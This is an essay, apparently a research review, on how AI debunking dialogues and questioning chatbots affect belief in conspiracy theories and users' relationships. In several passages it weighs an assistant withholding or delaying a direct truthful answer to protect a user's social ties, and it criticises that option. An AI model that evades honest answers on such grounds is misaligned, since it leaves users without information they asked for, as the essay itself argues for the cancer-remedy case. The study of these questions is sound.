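| Tom asks whether global warming is natural | The assistant may avoid a clear answer | It says that humans are the main cause, and offers to talk about his friends' views |
| Tom mentions the belief while writing a wedding speech for a friend | It helps with the speech and leaves the belief alone | It helps with the speech, and answers truthfully if he asks about the belief |
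| Tom asks whether the herbal remedy will cure his cancer | It says no, because the danger outweighs the exit cost | It says no immediately, and offers to help him explain his decision to his friends |

In the works discussed here, Williams, Kahan and Oktar explain why people keep certain beliefs, but they do not defend the strong version. Explaining why a belief is useful is different from advising others to leave it alone. Someone could build the strong version from Kahan's argument about expressive utility, but they would have to add that an assistant should serve the user's interests even when this leaves the public worse informed, which conflicts with Kahan's own concern about the public.

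The remedies that they do propose are closer to the weak version, and neither involves hiding evidence. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of Kahan's work, correct information is not enough, and public debate also needs protection from "toxic social meanings" that tie facts to group identities. For example, an assistant could explain the evidence on climate change without treating it as a victory for one political party. Williams wants communities to change which beliefs and habits of reasoning they reward. A single conversation can do little about that, although an assistant could avoid mocking the user's friends.

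The strong version is most plausible when the user has not asked about the belief. In the case of the wedding speech, the assistant would behave much the same under either version. The versions differ when Tom asks a direct question, because under the strong version the assistant would withhold an answer he wants based on a guess about his friends. Withholding it could also do him more harm than good if the guess is wrong, for example if his friends care less about the climate than the assistant supposed.

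The weak version avoids that problem, but it needs to differ from ordinary politeness, which the evidence-only view already allows. It differs mainly in what the assistant does besides answering. The assistant might ask Tom whether people close to him share the belief, warn him that the subject could cause friction, or help him plan what to say. A warning can also give Tom a reason to trust the belief less, even before he looks at the evidence, if it makes him realise that he has held it partly to fit in.

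Changing an AI's manner does not seem to make its corrections much less persuasive. Costello and colleagues ran inform-only dialogues in which the AI did far less to build rapport, and belief fell by about as much as usual. An assistant may therefore have some freedom to choose a warmer or cooler tone. But nobody has tested whether a warmer tone, a warning or help after the correction protects a user's social ties.

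Timing is the riskiest part of the weak version. An assistant might reasonably avoid bringing up climate change while Tom is planning a friend's funeral. But if it keeps waiting for a better moment, he may never hear the correction, and the result is the same as under the strong version. With the cancer remedy, even a short delay could make him miss the chance of effective treatment.

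## The case for coaching reasoning instead of correcting claims

With epistemic coaching, an assistant doesn't have to decide when to correct a user, because it can start discussing the belief immediately without saying whether it is true. The approach resembles street epistemology, in which people are asked how they came to hold a belief and how reliable their method was.

### How a coaching conversation works

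Suppose Ruth belongs to a group of home-schooling parents who believe the government adds fluoride to tap water to keep people docile. She mentions this to an assistant, which asks her to state the claim exactly. She says officials know fluoride makes people easier to control. The assistant asks how sure she is, from 0 to 100, and she says 80. It asks for her main reason, and she says three of her friends felt more alert after they bought water filters. Then it asks what would change her mind. Ruth says she would be less sure if people felt no different when they drank filtered water without knowing it. The assistant asks whether her friends knew about their filters. They did, and Ruth lowers her confidence to 65.

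Ruth leaves with a test that she chose herself, but with no information about how the theory would do on it. The assistant has not told her that the theory is false or explained what researchers know about fluoride and the brain, as it would have in a debunking dialogue.

### The argument for coaching

Ruth decides what to conclude. She chose which reason to examine and the standard it had to meet, so if she gives up the theory, she does so by her own judgment. This also answers the worry, drawn from Clifford's essay, about users who drop a theory only because an AI says it is false.

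Coaching may also let her set her own pace with the group. At 65, she has less to announce or hide than someone who has just learned that her friends are wrong. She can keep going to meetings, ask her friends whether they would notice a filter they didn't know about, and perhaps change her mind alongside them. A user corrected by an AI can also wait before telling anyone, so coaching only makes this easier.

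Coaching also has a practical advantage. An assistant that only asks questions can't mislead the user with an invented fact, and invented facts have persuaded people in experiments. The most ambitious argument is that Ruth might learn to ask such questions herself, and so reason better about the next claim she meets.

### What a questioning chatbot achieved

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested some of street epistemology's techniques in a survey of 2,036 Americans, reported in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. Until then, only anecdotes supported the method. Participants rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. For each person, the researchers chose a theory rated 6 or higher, preferably close to 8, because someone at 8 believes the theory but probably has some doubts. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot or to write about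 the theory on their own. A comparison group wrote about an ordinary claim about food that they agreed with, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

The chatbot, called Chip, ran on GPT-4 and talked with each person for about five minutes. It asked how they came to hold the belief, what reservations they had, and how they would view evidence against it.

| Group | Task | Fall in belief compared with the food group (0–10 scale) |
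|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Answer Chip's questions about the theory | 0.06 points more |
| Written reservations | List what stops you from fully endorsing the theory | 0.30 points more |
| Written reasons | List your reasons for believing the theory | 0.03 points more |
| Food | List your reservations about the food statement | – |

These figures adjust for age, education, gender and race. Belief fell significantly in every group, but no two groups differed significantly. The chatbot therefore had no detectable advantage over having people write down their own thoughts, and belief fell most among people who wrote about their reservations without any AI.

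Even the effect of reflection is uncertain, because the experiment had no group that only rated the same statement twice. Meyer and colleagues had picked statements that people rated highly, and high ratings tend to drop a little when people answer again, as Costello and colleagues found after the unrelated chats in *Just the Facts*. Meyer and colleagues also took the second rating immediately after the task, so it is unknown whether the lower ratings lasted.

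People who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate showed no significant change. This seems backwards, but Meyer and colleagues suspect these people were really reporting how sure they were of being right. The third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events also showed no significant change, whichever task they did.

Debunking dialogues may work better than coaching for committed believers. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell at every starting level, including among the most convinced fifth of participants. The comparison is loose because *Just the Facts* measured confidence in a single theory, while Meyer and colleagues measured a general outlook and did not test coaching against debunking. But people who have built friendships around a theory are probably more committed to it than most. If so, coaching may do the least for users who would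 lose the most socially by giving up the theory.

### Whether questions leave the user in charge

Meyer and colleagues say that their approach respects people's autonomy and avoids manipulation, but questions can still steer people towards a conclusion. Participants had read that Chip would only ask questions and not state facts or its own opinions. Chip had instructions, which participants did not see during the chat, to guide people gently towards contradictions in their beliefs and to challenge their assumptions. One of the two books that the researchers cite for street epistemology is Peter Boghossian's *A Manual for Creating Atheists* (2014), whose title strongly suggests that he expected the questions to lead people to atheism.

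The food group's results point to a deeper difficulty. Reflection lowered belief in ordinary statements about as much as belief in conspiracy theories, so it seems to reduce confidence whether or not a claim is true. An assistant that coaches only users whose beliefs it considers false is judging those beliefs without telling them. If it coaches everyone, it may weaken true beliefs along with false ones. Meyer and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn that someone could use such chatbots to make people doubt true claims.

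An AI can also loosen commitments that have nothing to do with misinformation. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a randomised trial in which students, and later a national online sample, spent four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by answering a fixed series of written questions. Those who talked with the AI ended less committed to their career plans. That may have been good for some of them, but in this trial, unlike in the chatbot experiment, talking with an AI had an effect beyond that of private reflection.

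Coaching is also a poor response to a direct question. If Ruth asks whether fluoride makes people docile and the assistant asks what she would count as evidence, it withholds the answer she wants. This gives her no more control than a vague answer meant to protect her friendships would. Coaching fits better when she mentions the belief in passing or asks for help thinking it through, and even then she should be able to ask for the evidence at any point.

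An assistant that states no facts cannot offer evidence to a user who is open to it. This happened in one of the sample conversations that Meyer and colleagues published. A participant nicknamed Francis believed that someone had murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to protect other people in his criminal network. Asked how he would respond to evidence for the official cause of death, Francis said that he would have to accept undeniable proof. Chip had no evidence to show him. It summarised his willingness to change his mind and gave him the code word to finish the survey.

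A coach could avoid this by supplying facts once the user has said what would count as evidence. Ruth's assistant could wait until she has described her test, then tell her whether anyone has carried it out. That would combine coaching with correction and keep the part of debunking that seems to account for most of its effect. But a coach that supplies facts can get them wrong, so it would lose the practical advantage of never stating a false one.

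### Whether AI conversations build lasting habits

If coaching changes how people reason, the change should show up later, on claims the AI never discussed. Corrections alone do not seem to have this effect. In the first 2024 debunking experiment, participants who went through a debunking dialogue changed their minds about a theory. But when they later rated their own openness to evidence, they scored almost exactly the same as the control group, as Costello and colleagues report in *Just the Facts*.

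In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested a skill, telling real news from fake, instead of an attitude. They followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake. They then discussed the headlines with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer, and judged new ones alone.

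Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the AI's help. On the new items, though, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

This result is less alarming than it looks. On items that participants judged at the start of each session, before talking with the AI, the decline was only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. They may have done badly at the end of sessions because they were tired or still relying on the AI. The study also had no group that did the same task without AI, and 38 of the 105 people recruited dropped out or failed attention checks. It is safer to conclude that the conversations built no lasting skill than that they damaged it. Participants' own impressions were a poor guide. Eighteen who started out sceptical came to believe that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes, but the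 group as a whole got no better.

The AI in this study was meant to persuade, but it sometimes asked questions. Rani and colleagues measured how its tactics correlated with people's accuracy at detecting fakes. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1) and higher accuracy when people worked alone afterwards (0.29). Asking people how confident they were correlated with lower accuracy alone afterwards (−0.42). This raises a doubt about street epistemology, which usually asks about confidence early in the conversation.

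These correlations are only suggestive. With 21 tactics to compare, a few were likely to stand out by chance. In sessions with more guiding questions, users were also more accurate before the AI had said anything, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have led the AI to ask more of these questions.

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment with a chatbot that relied on questions. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with false captions. The chatbot asked some of them to compare the caption with the image, consider the source and weigh the evidence, and then gave its own verdict. Others got a written explanation, a set of links or no correction.

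Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was better than the uncorrected group at telling true claims from false ones, but by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small effect. A week later, without the chatbot, the advantage was gone. The chatbot group had declined relative to the uncorrected group, although the decline was only borderline statistically significant.

Participants could sit through the questions and wait for the answer, and some apparently did, so this was not a pure test of coaching. Few participants commented at the end of their conversations, but most of those who did simply accepted the verdict, and one wrote, "I will accept this as fact". Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a better chatbot would demonstrate the whole procedure once, then leave out more steps each time as the user works through further claims over days or weeks. They did not test this design.

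The most encouraging result comes from *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026). Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. Psychologists have generally found it hard to change. Mahjabin and Baten cite a five-week philosophy course that introduced students to the idea without reliably making them humbler.

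In one experiment, 400 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 for 12 minutes. Half, the control group, had an unrelated conversation. For the other half, the AI explained intellectual humility, asked them to apply it to particular situations, and then asked for their own examples. This group's ratings of their own humility rose by 0.19 points more than the control group's on a seven-point scale, a moderate effect. The difference was the same size two weeks later. In the humility group, 14.5% improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5% of the control group.

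It is unclear what these participants had learned. The AI had taught them to value openness to other views and willingness to revise their beliefs, and the questionnaire then asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". Some may have become humbler, while others may just have learned which answers sound humble. Mahjabin and Baten reply that the wish to look good has little influence on such questionnaires, and that scores are related to behavior such as looking for new information. But those findings concern people who had not just been taught humility. The experiment did not measure whether participants handled evidence differently.

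Ordinary assistants may also be poor coaches unless someone designs them for it. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate lessons between a tutor and a student who believed a faulty argument. The tutor never explicitly challenged the student in 53% of the lessons, and in 90% its only strategy was to suggest considering the broader context and balanced perspectives. Twenty people who tried the researchers' own question-based tutor rated it above ordinary models. Those ratings are some evidence about the quality of the lessons, but they don't show what people can do a month later.

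There is evidence that a conversation with an AI can change, for at least two weeks, how people describe their own reasoning, but little evidence so far that it changes how they reason.

### What a habit of questioning could do to relationships

If coaching did produce a lasting habit, it could have wider social side effects than a correction. Suppose Ruth shares 20 beliefs with the other parents. A debunking dialogue might lead her to drop one. If coaching instead gave her an independent one in ten chance of dropping each belief, she would drop two on average, with an 88% chance of dropping at least one. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a weak habit could matter. This is a problem for the social-cost view, because an assistant can try to guess what Ruth would lose socially by giving up the fluoride theory, but it can't guess what she would lose through a habit when nobody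 knows which beliefs she will apply it to.

How much trouble this causes also depends on how each disagreement goes. If coaching doubles the number of subjects Ruth and her friends disagree about, but makes her so much easier to disagree with that each subject causes less than half as much friction, the total friction falls. Research on how people judge each other's reasoning gives some reason to expect both more friction and less.

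People do not always want their friends to be impartial. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo give the example of a person whose friend is accused of a crime. The evidence suggests that the friend is guilty, but loyalty is a reason to believe the friend is innocent. Across three studies, people treated moral considerations as a legitimate reason to believe things that the evidence did not support. The moral value of a belief also affected how much evidence people thought it needed. In a later paper, *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people feel justified in holding morally desirable beliefs themselves, even when they think they lack evidence for them.

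If the group accused Ruth's closest friend of taking money from its funds, the friend might expect Ruth to believe her, and might be hurt if Ruth asked what the bank statements show. The studies do not quite show this, because accepting that someone may believe out of loyalty is different from rejecting a person who won't. In an earlier conference version of the first paper, Cusimano and Lombrozo also note that others have often argued that people demand impartial reasoning from each other. The same friend might want Ruth to be impartial about water filters but loyal about the missing money.

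Coaching reasoning might cause less friction because humble people seem to get on better with others. According to the research that Mahjabin and Baten review, people with more intellectual humility have better conversations, including about politics, and are less prone to polarisation. Personality may partly explain this. In their own sample, people who rated themselves as humbler were also somewhat more agreeable, and agreeable people might have better conversations whether or not they doubt their opinions. Raising someone's humility in a 12-minute chat may therefore not bring the same benefits, and Mahjabin and Baten leave its effects on higher-stakes dealings with other people to future work.

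The effect on Ruth's relationships could depend largely on what she does with the habit. If she tells her friends that she is less sure than she used to be, they may find her easier to talk to. She might also start asking them how confident they are and what would change their minds, which they could find tiresome. And in a community that treats doubt itself as disloyal, she could suffer some of the social losses that come with leaving when her confidence is at 65 and she still thinks the theory is probably true.

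No one has observed any of this in people coached by an AI. Meyer and colleagues measured belief in a theory, Jaidka and colleagues measured judgements about news, and Mahjabin and Baten measured how people described themselves. None of the three experiments tracked participants' relationships with friends or family.

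## What happens to relationships when people give up a shared belief

Evidence on what people lose when they give up a shared belief has to come from people who changed their minds without AI. Former members of conspiracy communities describe losing friends and facing harassment. Relatives of believers describe relationships that got worse when the person took up the belief, which suggests that some relationships would improve if the person gave it up.

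### Leaving a community of believers

Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025), in *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, interviewed four people who had been active in online conspiracy communities and then left. One of the researchers spent several months observing these communities and getting to know possible participants, then approached nine people. Two refused because they were suspicious of the research, and three agreed but later withdrew. The remaining four came from three countries and, between them, had believed theories about a flat Earth, the 9/11 attacks, vaccines and cancer treatments.

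Participants said they were lonely when they found the videos that drew them in, one after several deaths in the family. The communities offered friendship quickly. One participant said that typing a slogan such as "the earth's flat" into a live chat was enough to get "loads of friends". Another recalled that members would invite newcomers home and introduce their children.

That participant also said that anyone who turned against the group became "lower than dirt". They left by deleting the group from their tablet without saying anything. When they turned the tablet on again six or seven months later, they found 128 missed calls from members, and they received abuse for believing in a round Earth again. Another participant said members had called people's employers. Before leaving, this person consulted others who knew the community, and they advised disappearing completely. One participant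 said some people who left came back because they were lonely or had been making money from the theory.

When these people left, they lost their friends and the standing they had gained as holders of secret knowledge, and some also faced punishment. Since loneliness had helped to bring them in, they may have had few other relationships to rely on.

The participant whose story most resembles a debunking dialogue had believed that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks. This person gradually changed their mind after a long conversation with a YouTuber who asked believers for the one thing that most convinced them and offered to debunk it. The participant had bought the theory's DVDs and put its stickers on a computer, but the paper does not quote them on shunning or harassment. All the quotations on those subjects come from the other three participants, who had been involved with flat-earth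 groups. The lack of such quotations from one person is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that what people lose by giving up a belief depends less on how strange the belief is than on how much of their social life depends on sharing it.

For *Learning from the Ex-Believers*, Engel, Phadke and Mitra (2023) interviewed former believers in more than 12 conspiracy theories, whose experiences spanned almost two decades. The paper reports depression, anxiety, distrust and social isolation among them, and compares these with the trauma of indoctrination. But it presents these problems as effects of involvement in conspiracy theories, so some of the isolation probably began before people left.

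Relationships can also sour before a belief weakens. Some of the people Engel and colleagues interviewed became disillusioned when they noticed inconsistencies in a theory, while others were put off by toxic and antisocial attitudes in the community. The second group's relationships may have soured first. A researcher who compared such a person's friendships before and after the change of mind might wrongly attribute the lost friendships to that change, even though their loss had contributed to it.

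Engel and colleagues also found that online recovery communities helped some people by connecting them with other former believers. Giving up a shared belief may therefore be easier for someone who can replace the relationships they lose. Someone who changes their mind alone, in conversation with an AI, may not know that such communities exist.

### The cost of staying quiet

Friends may notice a change of mind before the user tells them, because a group can see when a member stops joining in.

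In *Tribalism and tribulations* (2023), Lawson, Anand and Kakkar tracked interactions between 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. Users who did not share the fake news that others in their group shared had less interaction with them over time. The study measured what people did, in a far larger sample than interviews could offer.

The study did not measure belief. Some members who did not share the stories may never have believed them, and others may have believed them but seldom posted anything. A member already drifting away from the group might share less and hear from people less, without either causing the other. Fewer interactions on Twitter are also much less serious than 128 angry calls.

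Even so, the finding weakens the suggestion that a user can keep a change of mind private without consequences. For example, a woman's relatives might forward vaccine stories to each other every day. If she loses confidence in the stories and stops forwarding them, her relatives may notice her silence and write to her less, even though she hasn't told anyone she disagrees. She could keep forwarding stories she no longer believes, but then both she and whoever reads them would be worse off.

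### The comparison with leaving a religion

Matthias and colleagues compare flat-earth groups with cults and suggest that people who leave religious communities may face similar difficulties, but they interviewed nobody about leaving a religion. The comparison is useful mainly because some strict religions are explicit about what members lose by leaving.

Jehovah's Witnesses avoid socialising with people who formally leave or are expelled by elders, but members who simply stop attending do not face the same rule. Amish churches that practise shunning apply it to people who break their baptismal vows, so someone who leaves before baptism is usually not shunned. In both cases, the penalty follows a public act, so members can keep their friends as long as they don't reveal their doubts.

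Leaving a strict religion also differs from most cases of AI debunking. Many members grew up in the religion, so leaving can separate them from parents, siblings and a spouse, whereas the former flat-earthers mainly risked losing people they had met through the theory. Doubting members can also read a written rule and know roughly what to expect, while a flat-earther has to guess how an online crowd will behave. Leaving a strict religion is therefore a better guide to the worst case than to the typical one. It is most relevant to users whose marriage, childcare or job depends on a single community, religious or not.

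### Relationships between believers and non-believers

Toribio-Flórez and colleagues tested how conspiracy beliefs affect relationships in two pilot studies and five main studies. Participants rated their satisfaction with a relationship from 1 to 7. The figures for the pilot sample come from PsyPost, a psychology news site.

| Study | Participants | Task | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | 447 people in the UK | Rate relationships with people they knew, and estimate those people's conspiracy beliefs | Lower with people they thought believed more strongly |
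| Study 1 | 201 people in the UK | Name one believer and one non-believer, and rate both relationships | 4.67 with the believer, 6.02 with the non-believer |
| Study 2 | 801 people in the UK | Rate a relationship before and after imagining that the other person endorsed or rejected a conspiracy claim | Fell by 0.13 after endorsement, rose by 0.01 after rejection |
| Study 3a | 310 undergraduates | Imagine the same conversation, then rate the relationship | 5.73 after endorsement, 5.54 after rejection |
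| Study 3b | 300 people in the UK | Same as Study 3a | 5.22 after endorsement, 5.63 after rejection |
| Study 4 | 467 single Americans | Imagine a relationship with someone from a dating profile | 2.20 if the profile endorsed a conspiracy theory, 3.90 if it rejected the theory, 4.17 if it did neither |

The pilots and Study 1 have the advantage of asking about actual relationships. However, the large gap in Study 1 is hard to interpret because participants chose whom to compare. About 22% named a spouse or partner as their non-believer, while only 6% named one as their believer. People are probably happier with their partners than with their acquaintances regardless of their beliefs, so some of the gap may be unrelated to conspiracy theories.

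Study 2 avoided this problem. Before the survey mentioned conspiracies, participants named someone they knew. The researchers then randomly assigned them to imagine a conversation in which this person said either that official accounts of events such as the death of Princess Diana very often hide the truth, or that people can rely on those accounts. The effect was about an eighth of a point, far smaller than the gap in Study 1.

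The paper reports that endorsement lowered satisfaction more among people with weaker conspiracy beliefs (0.75 points) than among people with stronger ones (0.33 points). These figures can't both be right, because the average drop was only 0.13 points. If the 0.42-point gap between them is correct and centred on the average, satisfaction fell by about 0.34 points among the weaker believers and rose by about 0.08 among the stronger ones.

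The same scenario had opposite average effects in Studies 3a and 3b, which used different samples. The students in Study 3a averaged 5.15 on a scale of suspicion toward official accounts, where the midpoint was 4, and they expected to be happier with someone who shared their suspicion. The sample in Study 3b was less suspicious, averaging 3.95. Participants one standard deviation below that average rated the relationship 1.18 points lower when the other person endorsed the claim, while those one standard deviation above rated it 0.41 points higher.

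The published regressions imply that harm turns into benefit when the participant's own belief is about 4.9 in Studies 1, 2 and 3b, and about 4.4 in Study 3a. Both values are above the midpoint, so a half-hearted believer still seems to prefer the company of someone who rejects the theory. The agreement between studies may be partly luck, since Study 1 asked about specific theories and the others used a single general statement about official accounts hiding the truth. Many people could accept that statement without belonging to any conspiracy community.

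Study 4 shows a limit to the benefit of sharing a belief. One version of the dating profile endorsed a conspiracy theory, saying that the 2020 US election "was rigged". Stronger believers minded this less than others, but by the same calculation even the strongest would have preferred a profile that didn't mention the election. The result did not depend on participants' general political views. Agreement may help an existing friendship more than it helps a stranger.

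In Study 4, participants rated the profile that called the election fair about the same as the one that didn't mention it, and chance could explain the small difference. Former believers may therefore be able to regain the goodwill of non-believers by no longer bringing the subject up, without announcing that they have changed their minds.

Participants in Studies 3a and 3b also rated what they would do after the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 9 where low numbers meant steps such as meeting less often and 5 meant no reaction. In Study 3b, people who imagined an endorsement averaged 5.10, compared with 5.53 for a rejection. So on average, they did not expect to pull away from the believer after an endorsement, but expected to become slightly closer after a rejection. Weaker believers reacted much more strongly, with a difference of 1.46 points. They expected to distance themselves more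 than the believer would.

That last result fits the pandemic survey in which people low in conspiracy thinking were particularly likely to end contact. If the non-believer withdrew, a believer who later changes their mind can't repair the relationship alone, because the other person has to find out about the change and want to come back.

These experiments show that imagining a believer causes people to predict a worse relationship. This is narrower than PsyPost's description of them as causal evidence that conspiracy beliefs can damage relationships. People may misjudge how they would react to a real friend, because they would also remember that friend's years of kindness. Miculka and Imhoff's survey of real couples found little sign that couples with more similar conspiracy beliefs were happier, which is a reason to doubt that the predictions would come true in a marriage.

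Daniel Toribio-Flórez told PsyPost that his team had practical and ethical reasons for not persuading one person in a relationship to believe a conspiracy theory. The ethical objection is weaker for a debunking dialogue, because it is meant to remove a false belief.

### Families of QAnon followers

Relatives of QAnon followers have reported changes in their relationships. QAnon followers believe that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of powerful child abusers, and the Reddit forum r/QAnonCasualties is for people who feel they have lost someone to the movement. In an unpublished 2022 study described by Toribio-Flórez and colleagues, Mousaw surveyed 423 of the forum's users. They reported feeling less close and less satisfied with the relationship after the other person began to support QAnon, and said that they talked less often and less well.

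Unlike the Kent team's imagined conversations, the survey covered real relationships, but the forum attracts people with painful stories. A family untroubled by a relative's interest in QAnon would have no reason to join. People who are angry with a relative may also remember the earlier years as happier than they were. The survey therefore shows that some families suffered, but not how many.

Partners have received even less attention. In an interview for the University of Regina's *conspiracy connections*, a therapist describes clients who no longer recognised their spouse and felt "lost and alone". The therapist found very little research on the subject, then began a literature review and a pilot study based on interviews with partners.

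None of this research followed a family after the believer changed their mind. If QAnon drove a mother and son apart, they may not reconcile when she gives it up. She may have said things that he can't forget, or he may have stopped trusting her judgment about everything else. They may also have been arguing for years before she believed in QAnon. Reconciliation might still be common, but the surveys measured only the damage to relationships.

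### Why the direction depends on who shares the belief

A person who changes their mind can lose one relationship and improve another. Former flat-earthers lost their ties to fellow believers, while the Kent studies suggest that people with weak conspiracy beliefs would have welcomed the change. Whether someone gains or loses overall therefore depends on who is around them.

A rough calculation shows how much the mix of doubters and firm believers around a person could matter. If a man with 12 close friends and family members gives up his theory, and their reactions match the results of Study 3b, each doubter would become 1.18 points more satisfied with him and each firm believer 0.41 points less satisfied.

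| Doubters among his 12 ties | Firm believers | Total change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | −4.9 |
| 3 | 9 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 6 | +4.6 |
| 12 | 0 | +14.2 |

On these figures, he would need only three doubters among the 12 to roughly break even. That would be encouraging for debunking, because most people who believe a conspiracy theory have some friends or relatives who are not committed to it.

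The calculation understates the harm in close-knit groups. It assumes that believers react to a friend who has changed his mind as they would to one who had never believed, but the flat-earthers treated people who left as traitors. It also treats every loss as a small drop in satisfaction, such as 0.41 points, even when a friend cuts off contact entirely. If all nine believers in the second row did that, the warmth of the three doubters would do little to make up for it, particularly if one of the nine was his wife.

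Timing may make matters worse, because someone could lose the group well before his family trusts him again. A group can expel a member in an evening, but a sister who has heard a dozen theories might take months to believe that her brother has really given them up.

This mix can also hide changes in average results. If half of a study's participants grew closer to the people around them and the other half grew more distant, the average change could be zero. The German surveys described earlier found no link between changes in conspiracy belief and later changes in loneliness, possibly because gains and losses cancelled out. Another possible explanation is that most people's beliefs had changed too little for anyone to notice.

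### From leaving a community to losing 15 points of confidence

Most users who talk with a debunking AI will not become former members of a group. In *Just the Facts*, most believers did not cross the midpoint of the scale, and many would presumably still have called themselves believers if a friend had asked.

People can belong to a group while partly doubting its beliefs. All four people interviewed by Matthias and colleagues said that they had never completely accepted their community's teaching. They may have exaggerated their early doubts, since people don't like to admit they were completely fooled. If they remembered correctly, they were members in good standing while they had doubts, and trouble with the group came later. One participant publicly rebutted the group's argument after it asked for support in the participant's own profession, and said "that's really when they turned nasty".

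Study 1 of the Kent research allows a rough estimate of what a typical dialogue might do to a relationship. The standard dialogue's average fall of 14.6 points out of 100 is equivalent to about 0.9 points on the study's seven-point belief scale. In the study's regression, satisfaction changed with the other person's belief by an amount that depended on the participant's own:

- **A sceptical friend**, at 2 on the belief scale, was 0.49 points less satisfied for each extra point of belief in the other person. A drop of 0.9 would make this friend about 0.4 points more satisfied.
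- **A believing friend**, at 6, was 0.19 points more satisfied for each extra point. The same drop would make this friend about 0.2 points less satisfied.

Even these small figures are probably too high. They are based on the assumptions that the friend notices the change and that belief caused the whole difference in satisfaction, even though participants in Study 1 had picked different kinds of relationship to compare.

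The typical participant in a debunking experiment, then, seems unlikely to lose much socially by giving up a belief. The users most at risk are those who both change sides and depend on a group that punishes people for doing so. The experiments may have included few such people, since most participants were paid survey-takers, and we can't tell from the interviews how common they are among ordinary AI users.

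People who leave a community on their own also differ from people an AI persuades. They chose to go, and at least one of the four had time to ask others how to do it safely. A dialogue of about eight minutes gives people little time to prepare, but nobody in the experiments had to leave anything when it ended, so participants had time to prepare afterwards.

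## What studies of AI debunking show about users' social lives

Researchers designed the debunking experiments to measure belief, and most of what they learned about participants' social lives comes from a few extra survey questions. Some answers suggest friction with people who still believe, and others suggest warmer feelings towards the people a conspiracy theory accuses. None describes what happened to a particular friendship or marriage.

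### How people expect to treat those who still believe

In their second 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants soon after the conversation how they would react to people who promote or believe the theory each participant had named at the start.

| Intention | Response scale | Difference from the control group (β) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory | 1 to 3 | +0.39 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
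| Ignore or argue against people who believe it | 1 to 5 | +0.42 | 0.31 to 0.54 |
| Join a protest in support of it | 1 to 5 | −0.12 | −0.27 to 0.03 |

The differences are in standard deviations. If the answers were roughly bell-shaped, a difference of 0.42 would mean that in about 62% of random pairings of one person from each group, the person from the debunking group was more willing to ignore or argue with believers than the person from the control group.

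The 2024 paper lists the change in intentions shown by the first two results among the benefits of the dialogues, and treats it as a sign that participants took the AI's arguments seriously. Calling the change a benefit is reasonable if the believer is a stranger. Someone who unfollows an unknown account about faked moon landings loses very little, but unfollowing a brother-in-law could start a quarrel. As the paper describes them, neither measure distinguishes strangers from relatives.

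The second measure also combines two reactions that could affect a relationship in opposite ways. If a woman ignores her father's remark about vaccines, she may keep the peace, but if she argues with him, she may spoil the evening. "Ignore" could also mean either letting a remark pass or avoiding the person. The supplement describes the measure as a reaction to discussions with believers, which makes the first meaning a little more likely. The dialogue changed how people expected to deal with believers, but we can't tell from the result whether to expect more arguments or more silence.

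Either could matter more than the change in belief. The earlier estimate that a typical dialogue would make a believing friend about 0.2 points less satisfied assumed only that the friend noticed that the user's belief had weakened. A user who also began to argue would probably annoy the friend more.

Of the three questions, only the one about protest is known to mention the participant's own acquaintances, so it comes closest to measuring group belonging. It began, "If people you knew were going to engage in a protest or action", and asked how likely the participant would be to join in. Few people in either group wanted to protest, so the dialogue had little room to reduce their willingness. The result is compatible with no change or with a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It comes from only the second of the experiment's two rounds, because the wording in the first did not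 say which side the protest was on.

Costello and colleagues also tried to measure an action. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked whether the participant would sign it. Raters checked 404 of the petitions, and a majority agreed that the petition opposed the theory in only 199 cases, so the researchers discarded the results. That left only stated intentions, which people do not always carry out. The researchers recontacted only the participants in the first experiment, so they did not ask about these intentions again.

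The second experiment also included one question about general trust and one about personal trust, which presumably means trust in people the participant knows. The paper does not report whether the dialogue changed the answers. The researchers published their data, so someone could check this without a new experiment.

### When people close to the believer agree

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues measured embeddedness with a slider from 0 to 100, with labels for none, one or two, and all of the people close to the participant. The most embedded quarter of participants answered 80 or higher.

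The standard dialogue still lowered belief in that quarter. The supplement also covers the single tailored message, which seems to have worked less well for embedded beliefs.

| Version | Effect on less embedded beliefs | Effect on more embedded beliefs | Effect in the most embedded quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 14.3 points | 10.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Single message | 13.3 points | 6.0 points | 3.9 points |

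The effects are falls in belief relative to an unrelated chat. "Less" and "more" embedded mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

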